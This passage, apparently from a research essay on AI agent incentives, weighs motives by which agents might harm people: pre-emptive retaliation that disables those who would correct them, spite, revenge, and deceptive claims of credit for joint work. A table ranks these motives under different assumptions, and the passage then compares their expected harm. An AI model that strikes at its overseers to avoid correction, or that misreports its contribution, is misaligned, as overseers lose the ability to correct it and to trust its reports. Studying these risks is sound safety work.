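Anderson predicts that if developers reward agents according to how much each seems to have contributed to a joint task, agents will free ride and make deceptive claims of credit. They might also attack the best-behaved agent, but we can only infer this from the experiments on people. Judging each agent against a fixed standard would remove the reason for such attacks and the reward for relative-payoff spite. It wouldn't stop pre-emptive retaliation, because an agent can expect correction even when it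 has no rivals.

### Which one ranks first?

The ranking depends on what agents are able to do and how people use them.

| Assumption | Motive to rank first |
|---|---|
| Correction would frustrate the agent's goals, and the agent could disable those who correct it | pre-emptive retaliation |
| Agents control enormous resources, and the worst possible outcome matters most | harm-seeking spite |
| Agents can harass people but can't disable oversight | revenge |
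| Agents win selection or rewards by doing better than others | relative-payoff spite, or do-gooder derogation if good conduct decides the winner |

Pre-emption is arguably the most dangerous motive, because its assumptions require no unusual preference and become more plausible as agents grow more capable. This would change if developers can build agents that don't mind correction, since such agents would have no reason to strike first but could still be spiteful.

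Spite could also be the most dangerous motive if it rarely caused disasters but the ones it caused were far worse. Suppose pre-emption were 100 times as likely as harm-seeking spite to cause a disaster, but a disaster caused by spite would be 200 times as bad. Spite would then account for twice as much expected harm. Nobody has good estimates of either number, so people who agree about how each motive works can still reasonably disagree about which is more dangerous.
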